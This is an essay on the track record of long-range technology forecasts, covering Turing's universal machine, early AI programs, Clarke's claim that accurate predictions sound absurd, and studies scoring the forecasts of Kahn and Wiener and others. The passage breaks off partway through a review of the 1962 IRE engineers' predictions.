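# Do accurate far-future forecasts sound fantastic? The record of 1950s and 1960s predictions of machine intelligence

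## What was a thinking machine in 1950, and how did the computer become ordinary?

In the 1950s and 1960s computers were new and rare, filled rooms and mostly did arithmetic. The people who built them, and some novelists, began to write down what they expected computers to become. Some expected programs that would prove theorems, beat the world chess champion or hold a conversation. A few expected human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could do all the intellectual work an ordinary adult can do, and predicted when it would arrive.

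Those forecasts are a useful test of the idea that technology changes the world so thoroughly that an accurate account of life many decades ahead would sound absurd to people today. If that is right, sounding absurd is no reason to reject a forecast, but it is no reason to accept one either, since plenty of false forecasts sound absurd too. By late 2026 most of the dates that the early forecasters named had passed, so it is possible to check which of their predictions came true, and when.

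### Late and wrong are different failures

A forecast is wrong in direction if the event never happens or the opposite happens. It is wrong in timing if the event happens clearly earlier or later than predicted. When the predicted date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, nobody can be sure yet which kind of error it is.

For events that did arrive, a single number captures the size of the timing error. The delay ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait:

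$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{year the event came} - \text{year of the forecast}}{\text{year named in the forecast} - \text{year of the forecast}}$$

In an invented example, an engineer said in 1960 that a machine would iron shirts in ordinary homes by 1980, and the machine went on sale in 2000. The forecast wait was 20 years and the actual wait was 40, so the delay ratio is 2. If the machine had gone on sale in 1970, the ratio would be 0.5. If it still had not arrived in 2026, the ratio would be at least 3.3 (66 divided by 20), and that minimum would rise each year the machine failed to arrive. The ratio also accounts for how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Being 20 years late gives a ratio of 5 for a five-year forecast and 1.2 for a hundred-year one.

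A forecast can be judged only if it is definite. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could show to be false. They advise picking out the most reasonable checkable version of what a forecaster wrote, without strengthening or weakening it to suit the reader. This can take work. To check their example, a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, a reader would first have to find out what counts as an Omega point.

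The other danger is hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was foreseeable all along. It makes correct forecasts look obvious and wrong ones foolish. The best protection is to read a forecast in its author's own words, alongside what people knew that year. Muehlhauser (2016) did this for many old AI forecasts in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and concluded that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the most famous ones. He also asked whether he would have seen through the early optimism had he been there. He guessed that the most substantive critic of the time would have persuaded him, but said he couldn't be confident of it. His answer is introspection rather than measurement, but he asked the right question to consider before judging the early forecasters.

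### The machine in Turing's proof

Before the Second World War a computer was usually a person. Many thousands of human computers did calculations by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. A "computing machine" was any machine that did a human computer's work, and people didn't shorten the phrase to "computer" until around 1950.

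The British mathematician Alan Turing devised his machine to solve a problem in logic. The decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, was whether a mechanical procedure could determine, for any statement of formal logic, whether it is provable. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) showed that no such procedure exists. His proof required an exact definition of a procedure, so he defined one as something an imaginary machine could carry out.

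The machine has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time and can read the symbol there, replace it, and move one square left or right. The machine is always in one of a small number of states, which are like the positions of a dial. A rule table determines everything the machine does. For each pair of state and symbol, it gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

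Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* reproduces Turing's first example, a machine with a table of four lines. The machine starts on an empty tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. Textbooks today mostly use machines that start from an input and stop, which are easier to follow. The table below describes one that adds one to a binary number. The head starts on the leftmost digit, in the state "seek".

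| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

The machine's input is 101, which is five in binary. In the trace, B is a blank square and bold marks the square under the head.

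| Step | State | Tape | What the rule table dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seek | **1** 0 1 B | leave the 1, go right |
| 2 | seek | 1 **0** 1 B | leave the 0, go right |
| 3 | seek | 1 0 **1** B | leave the 1, go right |
| 4 | seek | 1 0 1 **B** | go left, change to "carry" |
| 5 | carry | 1 0 **1** B | write 0, go left |
| 6 | carry | 1 **0** 0 B | write 1, stop |

The tape now holds 110, which is six in binary. The state determines how the machine responds to the digit it reads. In steps 3 and 5, the head reads the same 1 in the same square, but it leaves the digit unchanged in "seek" and changes it to 0 in "carry".

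So far each task needs its own machine, because each has its own table. The step that matters for the history of the computer is the next one, to which Turing gave two sections of the paper. A rule table is only a list of symbols, and a list of symbols can go on a tape. Abbreviate the states to S, C and H (for stop) and the moves to R, L and N, and the whole adding machine becomes thirty characters:

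S00RS S11RS SBBLC C10LC C01NH CB1NH

A second machine has a fixed table of its own. Its tape carries those thirty characters, then the input 101, then a note of the adding machine's current state and the digit it has reached. The note starts with state S and digit 1, so the second machine searches the coded rules for the group that begins with S1. The rest of that group is 1RS, so it writes a 1, shifts its place-marker one digit to the right, and leaves the state at S. Then it goes back to find the group for the new state and digit. By repeating these steps, it does whatever the adding machine would have done, although nobody designed it to add.

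With a different string of rules on its tape, the same machine can multiply, sort names, or imitate any other machine for which someone can write out a table. This is a universal machine, which can carry out any computation, without a change of hardware, once it is given a written description of that computation. Turing's actual coding, which he called the standard description, was more laborious than the one above, but the principle is the same.

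### One machine or many?

The idea of a universal machine was not obvious to engineers of the time, though it seems so now that almost everyone carries one. Copeland and Proudfoot write that engineers in 1936 thought in terms of different machines for different purposes. During the war, the mathematician Max Newman showed Turing's paper to his colleague Tommy Flowers, the engineer behind the British codebreaking machine Colossus, but Flowers did not follow it up. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer* that few people in the 1940s understood how Turing's work related to actual computers.

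The most quoted piece of evidence comes from Howard Aiken, who conceived the Harvard Mark I, a huge electromechanical calculator built by IBM and unveiled at Harvard in August 1944. Aiken said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as a machine for making out department-store bills, he would regard it as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". The remark is genuine. *Bessie*, the historian Paul Ceruzzi's chapter on the Mark I, opens with it and traces it to a lecture called "The Future of Automatic Computing Machinery", on page 33 of a volume printed in Darmstadt in 1956. Other sources, including *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021), date it to 1955. Both dates are probably right, because the April 1956 issue of the magazine Computers and Automation lists a conference on electronic computers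 at Darmstadt on 25 to 27 October 1955, and the printed volume looks like its proceedings.

*Unfair to Aiken* (Copeland, 2004) argues that people who overlooked the context of a lecture by Aiken, a leading builder of computers, misread it. The usual account is that he had failed to grasp, twenty years after Turing's proof, that one machine can do everything. According to Cook's summary of Copeland's account, the lecture was about what is practical. Aiken pointed out that scientific work puts a small amount of data through complicated processing, while business work puts a large amount of data through simple processing, so a machine designed for one is far from ideal for the other.

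The design of the Mark I makes this reading easy to believe. Business equipment of the 1930s handled eight to ten digits, with the decimal point fixed for dollars and cents. Aiken asked for registers of twenty-three digits because scientific quantities can be very large or very small, so he knew from designing hardware that scientific and business work had different requirements. One of Cook's readers adds that the British business computer LEO had been in use for years by then, and that IBM was selling the 701 for science and the 702 for business. Aiken could hardly have thought that commercial computing was impossible.

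In context, the remark is a decent description of the industry in 1955 but a bad guide to what came later, when the two product lines merged. It is therefore a poor example of an expert missing the obvious. Allen Astin, director of the US National Bureau of Standards, anticipated later developments better. On 27 October 1955, the last day of the Darmstadt conference, he told a congressional subcommittee that automatic computing had uses in banks, insurance companies, retailers, government agencies and laboratories, because all of them were processing numbers and information on a growing scale. Computers and Automation printed his testimony in the issue that listed Aiken's conference.

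People's actions are better evidence that universality was hard to see. Ceruzzi writes that in 1944 IBM's engineers and executives did not clearly distinguish a general-purpose computer from a fancier calculator. The company took on the Mark I as a military project, with no thought of a product line. Whatever Aiken meant about department stores, he resisted the design change that made the universal machine practical.

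### From punched tape to the pocket

That change was the stored program. To give Colossus or the American ENIAC a new task, operators had to re-route cables and set switches by hand. The Mark I was more flexible because it took its instructions from punched paper tape, but to repeat a block of instructions, operators had to punch the block again and again along the tape or glue the ends of the tape together to make a loop (Copeland and Sommaruga, 2015, *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*). A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, where it can return to any of them at electronic speed as often as it needs, and operators can give it a new job by loading new instructions.

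Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the stored-program concept. Copeland and Proudfoot trace it to Turing's 1936 paper, which described a machine with its rules written on the tape beside the data. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, call the confusion around the term endemic and date the new approach to 1945, crediting the mathematician John von Neumann and his collaborators. The disagreement has some bearing on forecasting, because a sound argument that one machine could do the work of any other computing machine had been in print since 1936, and many of the people who later built such machines do not seem to have worked from it.

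The first stored-program electronic computer ran at Manchester on 21 June 1948, and four more followed in 1949. Computers went on sale in 1951, with the Ferranti Mark I in Britain and UNIVAC in the United States. The first three UNIVACs went to the Census Bureau, the Air Force comptroller and the Army Map Service. IBM brought out the 701 in 1952. Private customers who needed only a calculation had been able to hire IBM's earlier SSEC, a huge half-electronic machine behind a window on 57th Street in New York, for $300 an hour. In 1954 the Californian G15 became the first computer to stand beside a desk and serve one person.

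Transistors then replaced vacuum tubes, which were bulky and unreliable. In the 1970s manufacturers began to put a whole processor on one chip, and by the end of that decade families were buying home computers. Smartphones became common after 2007. A phone is still a universal machine with finite memory, as the Manchester computer was. The main difference is that the phone is millions of times faster and costs a few weeks' wages at most.

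Even this success story includes errors of timing and direction. Maurice Wilkes, who led the team that built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, recalled in his 1967 Turing Lecture, *Computers Then and Now*, that the first of the more ambitious computers took much longer than expected to finish and prove themselves. Turing circulated his design for one of them, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE, at the end of 1945. A pilot model worked in 1950 and the full machine in 1958. Turing's employers at the National Physical Laboratory accepted that one machine could do every kind of job, but wrongly concluded that Britain would need only one. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, they thought the ACE would meet the computing needs of "the whole country".

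### The first programs that people called intelligent

"Thinking machine" was a loose term in 1950. The press had already applied such language to plain calculators. *Popular Science Monthly* called the Mark I a "Robot Mathematician" in 1944, and in 1949 the computer writer Edmund Berkeley published a book on the machines of the day called *Giant Brains, or Machines that Think*. Specialists meant something narrower. Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, finds the clearest statement of it in a 1950 article on chess by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon pointed out that a general-purpose computer could work on things other than numbers, such as words or chess positions. It could also proceed by trial and error and accept good but imperfect answers.

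This depended on the conditional branch, an instruction to compare two stored values and go to one part of the program or another depending on the result. A branch lets a program's next step depend on its earlier results. Anthony Oettinger at Cambridge used it in the early 1950s to write a shopping program for the EDSAC computer. Given an item to buy, the program tried shops at random in a small simulated world until it found one that stocked the item, then saved the shop's location so that it could go straight there the next time. It also saved the locations of other goods it came across, which Oettinger called curiosity. Wilkes was wary of such words. He thought "think" was worth applying to a branching instruction only if it gave engineers a convenient technical term. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a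 judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He also made a forecast about the game for the year 2000.

The field got its name from a funding proposal. On 31 August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon proposed a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on "artificial intelligence", McCarthy's phrase. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. The conjecture had no date attached, and nobody has refuted it. They also predicted that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's main problems in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal's predictions wildly inaccurate, but add that at the time it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available.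 The four men knew computers as well as anyone; Rochester had organised the logic of the IBM 701.

They could also point to programs that worked, or nearly did. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had turned from chess to proving theorems in logic, and by December 1955 they had worked through their program, the Logic Theorist, by hand. The Johnniac computer printed the program's first proof in August 1956. At IBM, Arthur Samuel had a program playing draughts (checkers, in America) on the 701 in 1952, and Cordeschi dates a version that learned from experience to 1954. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012), by the science writer Brian Hayes, describes how it played people and itself, learned from its wins and losses, and quite early on began to beat Samuel. Experienced players saw that it had no sustained strategy, but in the 1950s it was startling that a program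 could beat the man who wrote it.

### How a surprise disappears

Draughts programs eventually stopped startling people. In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on a program called Chinook. It became world champion in 1994, when Marion Tinsley, the best human player of the era, withdrew because of illness after six drawn games. Chinook looked at least nineteen moves ahead and stored the outcome of every position with eight or fewer pieces, more than 443 billion positions in all. By 2007 the group had proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Today a draughts program is trivial, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

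This is the AI effect, in which people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine does it. Hayes notices this tendency in himself when he writes about translation programs that match phrases by statistics and use no grammar. He is tempted to protest that the computer has "solved the problem but missed the point", but a few lines later he wonders whether children learn to speak so differently.

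There is a fair case for no longer calling draughts programs intelligent, since people who changed their minds may simply have learned more about what draughts requires. According to a passage Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Programs then won at board games through search and memory, so it was reasonable to conclude that the games had never required that core. Samuel wanted to find out how learning works, and Chinook, though a strong player, did not help with that.

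Despite the AI effect, a forecast should still be scored by the test the forecaster set. Someone who says that a machine will beat the champion is right on the day it does, whatever the method. But the AI effect does distort the reader's sense of what was surprising, and arithmetic is the extreme case. It was skilled paid work for thousands of people, then a feat for a robot mathematician, and within a generation or so a function on a cheap calculator that nobody would call thought. Anyone who looks back for forecasts that sounded fantastic and came true will tend to miss the ones that came true most completely, because they no longer sound fantastic.

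Able engineers found the universal computer unlikely or did not foresee it, yet within a lifetime it was a household object. Unlikely ideas can therefore become ordinary, but this example doesn't show how often they do. People tell the computer's story because it worked. Calculating a base rate, the share of all forecasts of a given kind that come true, would also require the failures, most of which nobody wrote down. Even a careful list would depend on the year someone made it. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose calculating machine in the nineteenth century but completed only fragments of it, and Ceruzzi writes that in the 1930s some people remembered him as a failure and an impossible dreamer. A list of absurd ideas made in 1935 would have placed his engine among the failures, although the Mark I was running at Harvard nine years later.

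## Does an accurate forecast of the far future have to sound fantastic?

In September 1964 the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke began a talk about the future on the BBC science programme *Horizon* with a warning about forecasting. If a prophet's predictions sound reasonable, he said, progress will make him look ridiculously conservative within twenty years, or fifty at most. If by some miracle a prophet could describe the future exactly, "his predictions would sound so absurd, so far-fetched" that everybody would laugh at him. Observational Epidemiology's *Remembering the future* (2017) transcribes the passage.

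Clarke then told his viewers that they had a chance of seeing the future as it would be only if what he said seemed unbelievable. Taken literally, this means that a forecast must sound unbelievable to be accurate. It doesn't mean that an unbelievable forecast is likely to be right, although a viewer could easily get that impression.

In *The Shape of the Future*, a 1963 review of a book by Clarke, Crichton wrote that most recent predictions looked "unaccountably timid" in retrospect. Kevin Kelly later developed Clarke's warning in *The Futurist's Dilemma*, published in The Technium, arguing that any believable prediction will be wrong and nobody will believe a correct one. He said 99 per cent of predictions are not unreasonable enough, but this figure is a guess rather than a count.

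### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke had given his reasons in the book that Crichton reviewed, *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He sorted the mistakes of past forecasters into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see the inescapable conclusion. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

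Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is that of Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, on flight. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter in which Clarke quotes Newcomb's essay on the subject. Newcomb claimed to have shown, as completely as any physical fact can be shown, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would let people fly long distances. The essay was getting wide publicity at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to a pair of wings.

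In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, Newcomb argued that small flying machines have an advantage over large ones. If one machine is twice as large as another of the same shape in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. He therefore expected the first successful flyer to be built by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would need some new metal or some new force.

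The geometry is correct, but the comparison leaves out speed. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so the larger machine can support its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Flying faster takes an engine with more power for its weight, and by December 1903 the Wrights had one that was good enough. "Failure of nerve" is an odd name for a mistake that came from a lack of knowledge. Clarke himself says that Newcomb tried to marshal the facts of aerodynamics without understanding the subject.

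Clarke's example of a failure of imagination, in the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, is the French philosopher Auguste Comte. In 1835 Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never learn what they were made of. Astronomers later learned this with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours, where dark lines at particular colours show which chemical elements are present. Clarke doesn't blame Comte, because nobody could have imagined the instrument, but he concludes that something impossible by every known method may turn out to be easy after a discovery.

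Clarke did not always keep to his own definition. In a talk about the year 2001, he told the story of the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination too, but no vital fact was undiscovered. The telephone existed, and the engineer failed to see how people would use it. This is a different and probably more common mistake, and it produces forecasts that understate the consequences of a machine even when they are right about the machine itself.

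Clarke picked cases in which an expert wrongly called something impossible, so his stories can't show how often such experts are right. In an example from Newcomb's article, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd, but the scientists were right.

### Were reasonable forecasts really too timid?

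Clarke believed that the future would surprise people even more than the past had. Observational Epidemiology objects that he was generalising from an unusual period. In the 1880s it really was hard to imagine the world of twenty or thirty years later, and a forecaster could hardly help being too conservative. Clarke assumed that this pace of change would "inevitably" continue and increase.

The economist John Kay made a similar point about the forecasts that the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published in the 1960s. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), Kay argues that a writer in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. He suggests that this one sector has misled people about how fast everything else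 is changing.

Air travel supports Kay's view. Airliners in 2026 cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as the jets of 1964. A forecaster who predicted this in 1964 would have sounded unadventurous but been right, except for a few supersonic aircraft that have since been retired.

Clarke could reply that a forecast of stagnation may also sound absurd. Suppose someone had said in 1964 that people would walk on the Moon within five years, stop going there three years later, and not return for at least half a century. That forecast would have been accurate, and it would have seemed very strange to an audience excited about space. This is a fair defence of his claim, but it changes what the claim means. A forecast sounds absurd when it conflicts with what its audience expects, and the audience may expect too much as easily as too little. An absurd-sounding forecast therefore doesn't have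 to predict dramatic technology, and a forecaster who tries to be accurate by being as bold as possible has misread the advice.

### Can anyone predict an invention?

There is also a philosophical argument that the future must surprise us. Karl Popper gave a version of it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the belief that history follows laws that allow scientists to foretell it. What people know strongly influences the course of history. But nobody can work out today what people will first discover tomorrow, because anyone who worked it out would know it today. So nobody can foretell the parts of history that depend on new knowledge.

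To predict a new concept in detail, a forecaster must already have the concept. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation between two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

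This argument is convincing, but it only rules out forecasts that specify the new idea itself. People can still predict what a future machine will do without knowing how it will work. Clarke quotes the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who wrote of fast chariots that need no animals and of flying instruments in which a man sits at his ease. Clarke says that everything in the passage has come true, which is too generous. Bacon was right that people would fly in machines, but his machine beats the air with artificial wings like a bird, and aircraft don't.

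The history of computing has the same pattern. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, described the Memex, a desk-sized library in which a reader could follow links from one document to another. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, two computer engineers at Microsoft, call Bush prophetic about this but point out that his design depended on dry photography and was completely impractical. Charles Babbage's mistake was to think in terms of gears. Bell and Gray conclude that a forecaster may have a clear vision but is probably completely wrong about the future technology.

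Forecasts of thinking machines in the 1950s were mostly of this permitted kind. A forecaster needs the ideas of a program and of chess to predict that a program will beat the world chess champion, and both ideas existed in the 1950s. Popper's point is a stronger objection to the dates in these forecasts. If a project depends on discoveries that nobody has made, the forecaster doesn't know how many there are or how hard they will be, so he has little basis for saying that they will take ten years rather than fifty.

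The argument also helps explain why some true forecasts would sound fantastic. Clarke divides modern machines into those that great thinkers of the past would have understood and those that would have baffled them. Archimedes or Leonardo could have followed the workings of a diesel engine, once over his surprise at the quality of the metalwork, but not those of a nuclear reactor. Clarke imagines telling a physicist of about 1890 that suddenly bringing two pieces of a certain metal together will release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist would call it nonsense and explain that energy has to come from some source, and that none he knew of could supply so much.

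A physicist in 1890 who rejected every claim of energy from nowhere would have been wrong about uranium, but his answer would still have been sensible because nearly all the other claims were false. Inventors have brought physicists many devices that supposedly produce such energy, and apart from misunderstandings, all of them have failed.

In a series of blog posts in 2007, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the habit of treating absurd-sounding things as improbable the "absurdity heuristic", and the systematic mistakes it causes "absurdity bias". He gave hindsight bias as one reason the future keeps seeming more absurd than people expect, because it stops them from learning to expect surprises as large as past ones. But the heuristic could cause some bad mistakes and still be right most of the time. Finding out whether it is requires counting the false forecasts as well as the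 true ones.

### What sounding fantastic says about a forecast

It is easy to confuse the claim that true forecasts tend to sound fantastic with the claim that fantastic forecasts tend to be true. The first can hold without the second, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people are professional basketball players.

In 1901, Newcomb expected the twentieth century to progress along lines that no one could anticipate, with results that might seem more surprising than the airship if a prophet could describe them. He also noted that someone in 1801 imagining the wonders of the nineteenth century would probably have thought of flying machines, which did not arrive in that century, and missed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, which did. Yet he rejected the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He was right about the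 logic but wrong about the aeroplane, so a forecaster has to get the details of the particular case right as well as reason soundly about forecasts in general.

Even if most true forecasts sound fantastic, as Clarke says, most fantastic-sounding forecasts can still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that people make 1,000 forecasts about the far future and 100 come true. Of those 100, 70 sounded fantastic at the time, so Clarke is right in this example. But 720 of the 900 false forecasts sounded fantastic too, so only 70 of the 790 fantastic-sounding forecasts came true.

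| | Sounded fantastic | Sounded sober | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Did not come true | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |
| Share that came true | 8.9% | 14.3% | 10% |

In this world, 8.9 per cent of fantastic forecasts are true (70 out of 790), compared with 14.3 per cent of sober ones (30 out of 210). A forecast that sounds fantastic is therefore less likely to be true, even though most true forecasts (70 out of 100) sound fantastic.

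Now suppose that only 450 of the 900 false forecasts sounded fantastic and nothing else changes. Of the 520 fantastic forecasts, 70 (13.5 per cent) are true, and of the 480 sober ones, 30 (6.3 per cent) are true. A fantastic forecast is now more likely to be true than a sober one, although the true forecasts are the same as before.

What decides the matter is how common fantastic-sounding forecasts are among the true ones compared with the false ones. In terms of odds, meaning the number of true forecasts for each false one:

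$$\text{odds that a fantastic forecast is true} = \text{odds for any forecast} \times \frac{\text{share of true forecasts that sound fantastic}}{\text{share of false forecasts that sound fantastic}}$$

The odds for any forecast here are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. In the first case the fraction is 70% divided by 80%, or 0.875, which lowers the odds slightly. In the second it is 70% divided by 50%, or 1.4, which raises them. If the fraction were 1, how a forecast sounds would carry no information.

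Even the strongest form of Clarke's claim gives little reason to believe a fantastic forecast. Suppose that all 100 true forecasts sound fantastic, and so do 720 of the 900 false ones. Then every sober forecast is false and can be rejected, but a fantastic forecast is still true only 12.2 per cent of the time (100 out of 820), barely above the 10 per cent for all forecasts. A fantastic forecast would be more likely true than false only if fewer than 100 of the false ones sounded fantastic. That seems very unlikely, because absurd ideas are easy to invent and there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right.

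Clarke wrote in 1962 that calling a project fantastic is no argument against it. That is correct in the second example and mistaken in the first. He also made the much stronger claim that anything theoretically possible will happen in practice, whatever the technical difficulties, if people want it enough. This claim seems impossible to test, because when a possible thing fails to appear, Clarke can always say that people didn't want it enough. Kay wrote in 1998, for example, that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but nobody wanted them.

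### How often have long-range forecasts come true?

A real base rate should replace the invented 10 per cent. The most useful single source for one is Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and the book became the founding text of professional futurology.

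Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities judge each forecast separately, on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016).

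Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. The four forecasts that the judges rated highest were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four lowest included two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, and one of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

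Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had a steady trend in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling, each improvement brought in more users and contributors, and a forecaster could extend the trend. The trend was visible at the time, which makes the explanation less suspect even though Albright found it after seeing which field did best. Bell and Gray report that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year from 1958 until about 1972, so Kahn and Wiener had several years of data.

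This counts against Clarke's view that accurate forecasts must sound absurd. If he were right, professional forecasters should have done worst in computing, where the world changed most and where, by Kay's account, forecasters expected too little. They did best there, with forecasts that a businessman in 1967 could probably have accepted. The hibernation forecasts sounded far more fantastic and turned out to be wrong.

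Eight examples from the two ends of a list are weak evidence. Muehlhauser also points out that no one polled experts in 1967 on how likely they thought each innovation was, so it's difficult to tell which forecasts on the whole list were surprising at the time and which were obvious.

He also compares the results with the authors' confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item a responsible person could argue for a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That works out at probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. The main list was supposed to be more likely than the second, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on it a chance of more than 83 per cent. If he is right, they expected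 at least 83 of the 100 innovations and got about 45. (They also said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes them hard to pin down.)

So in this case the typical error of serious, well-informed forecasters was to expect too much. Kelly's estimate that 99 per cent of predictions are too cautious doesn't fit this list, where most items failed because the innovation did not arrive. But the list doesn't show what its authors left out, which is where excessive caution would mostly appear.

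Two older studies reached similar conclusions. George Wise's *The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) examined a large collection of American forecasts and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts had done only slightly better than other people. *Megamistakes* (1989), by the marketing professor Steven Schnaars, found that most forecasts of new markets had failed. Schnaars blamed technological wonder, arguing that forecasters were so fascinated by what a product could do that they forgot to ask whether customers would pay for it. He made an exception for computers.

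If Schnaars is right about the cause, the first table above is closer to reality than the second. Forecasters and the journalists who quote them would favour impressive ideas over useful ones, so most false forecasts would sound fantastic. But he studied products for sale, which customers can refuse, usually in favour of a dull alternative. His conclusion may not hold for scientific or military technology, which has fewer buyers who are less sensitive to price.

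### A more flattering result from the 1990s

Military forecasts seem to have a better record. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 statements from 1990s forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their five groups of sources included a news magazine, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

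Accuracy again differed by field. The 38 statements about information, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Sensing did best, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at visible targets did worst, at 0.50. When Kott and Perconti counted every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 as correct, 36 of the information forecasts and 30 of the physical ones passed. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. When they required a mark above 0.5, 32 and 27 passed, a gap that would arise by chance about once in 29 times.

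This supports Albright's finding well, because the forecasters, the decade and the judges were all different. It gives less support to his explanation, because Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious and suggest that the nature and maturity of the technologies may matter.

The 0.76 should be read with more caution. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess, removed caveats such as "if research makes enough progress", and gave partial credit. They counted a technology as available if any developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it to experimental use. That is a sensible test of whether engineers can build something, but it is much easier to meet than a forecast that armies will depend on it. The judges also worked for the same army as Kott and Perconti, whose laboratory has an interest in showing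 that long-term research planning works.

### Engineers in 1962 on the year 2012

The closest thing to a test of forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s is a 1997 review by Bell and Gray. For its fiftieth anniversary in May 1962, the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) asked engineers to describe the next fifty years in a special issue of its *Proceedings*. Bell and Gray checked the forecasts of three contributors 35 years later.

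Simon Ramo, a founder of the engineering company TRW, predicted several technologies that are now ordinary. He foresaw a national network with databases for scholars, lawyers and patients, as well as simulation in engineering design and electronic reservations and payments.

Marvin Camras, a pioneer of magnetic recording, was right about some things and wrong about others. He correctly predicted home shopping, home education and electronic payment. He thought people would do these things with a small memory pack holding 10<sup>20</sup> bits, or about 12.5 million terabytes. Bell and Gray doubted that anyone could make one even by 2047 without some new material, and the pocket drives of 2026 hold at most a millionth as much. People instead use a small device that fetches what they need from a network. Camras also expected pipelines to deliver food, drugs and fuel to the home as particles suspended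 in liquid. No such pipelines exist, at least for food and drugs.

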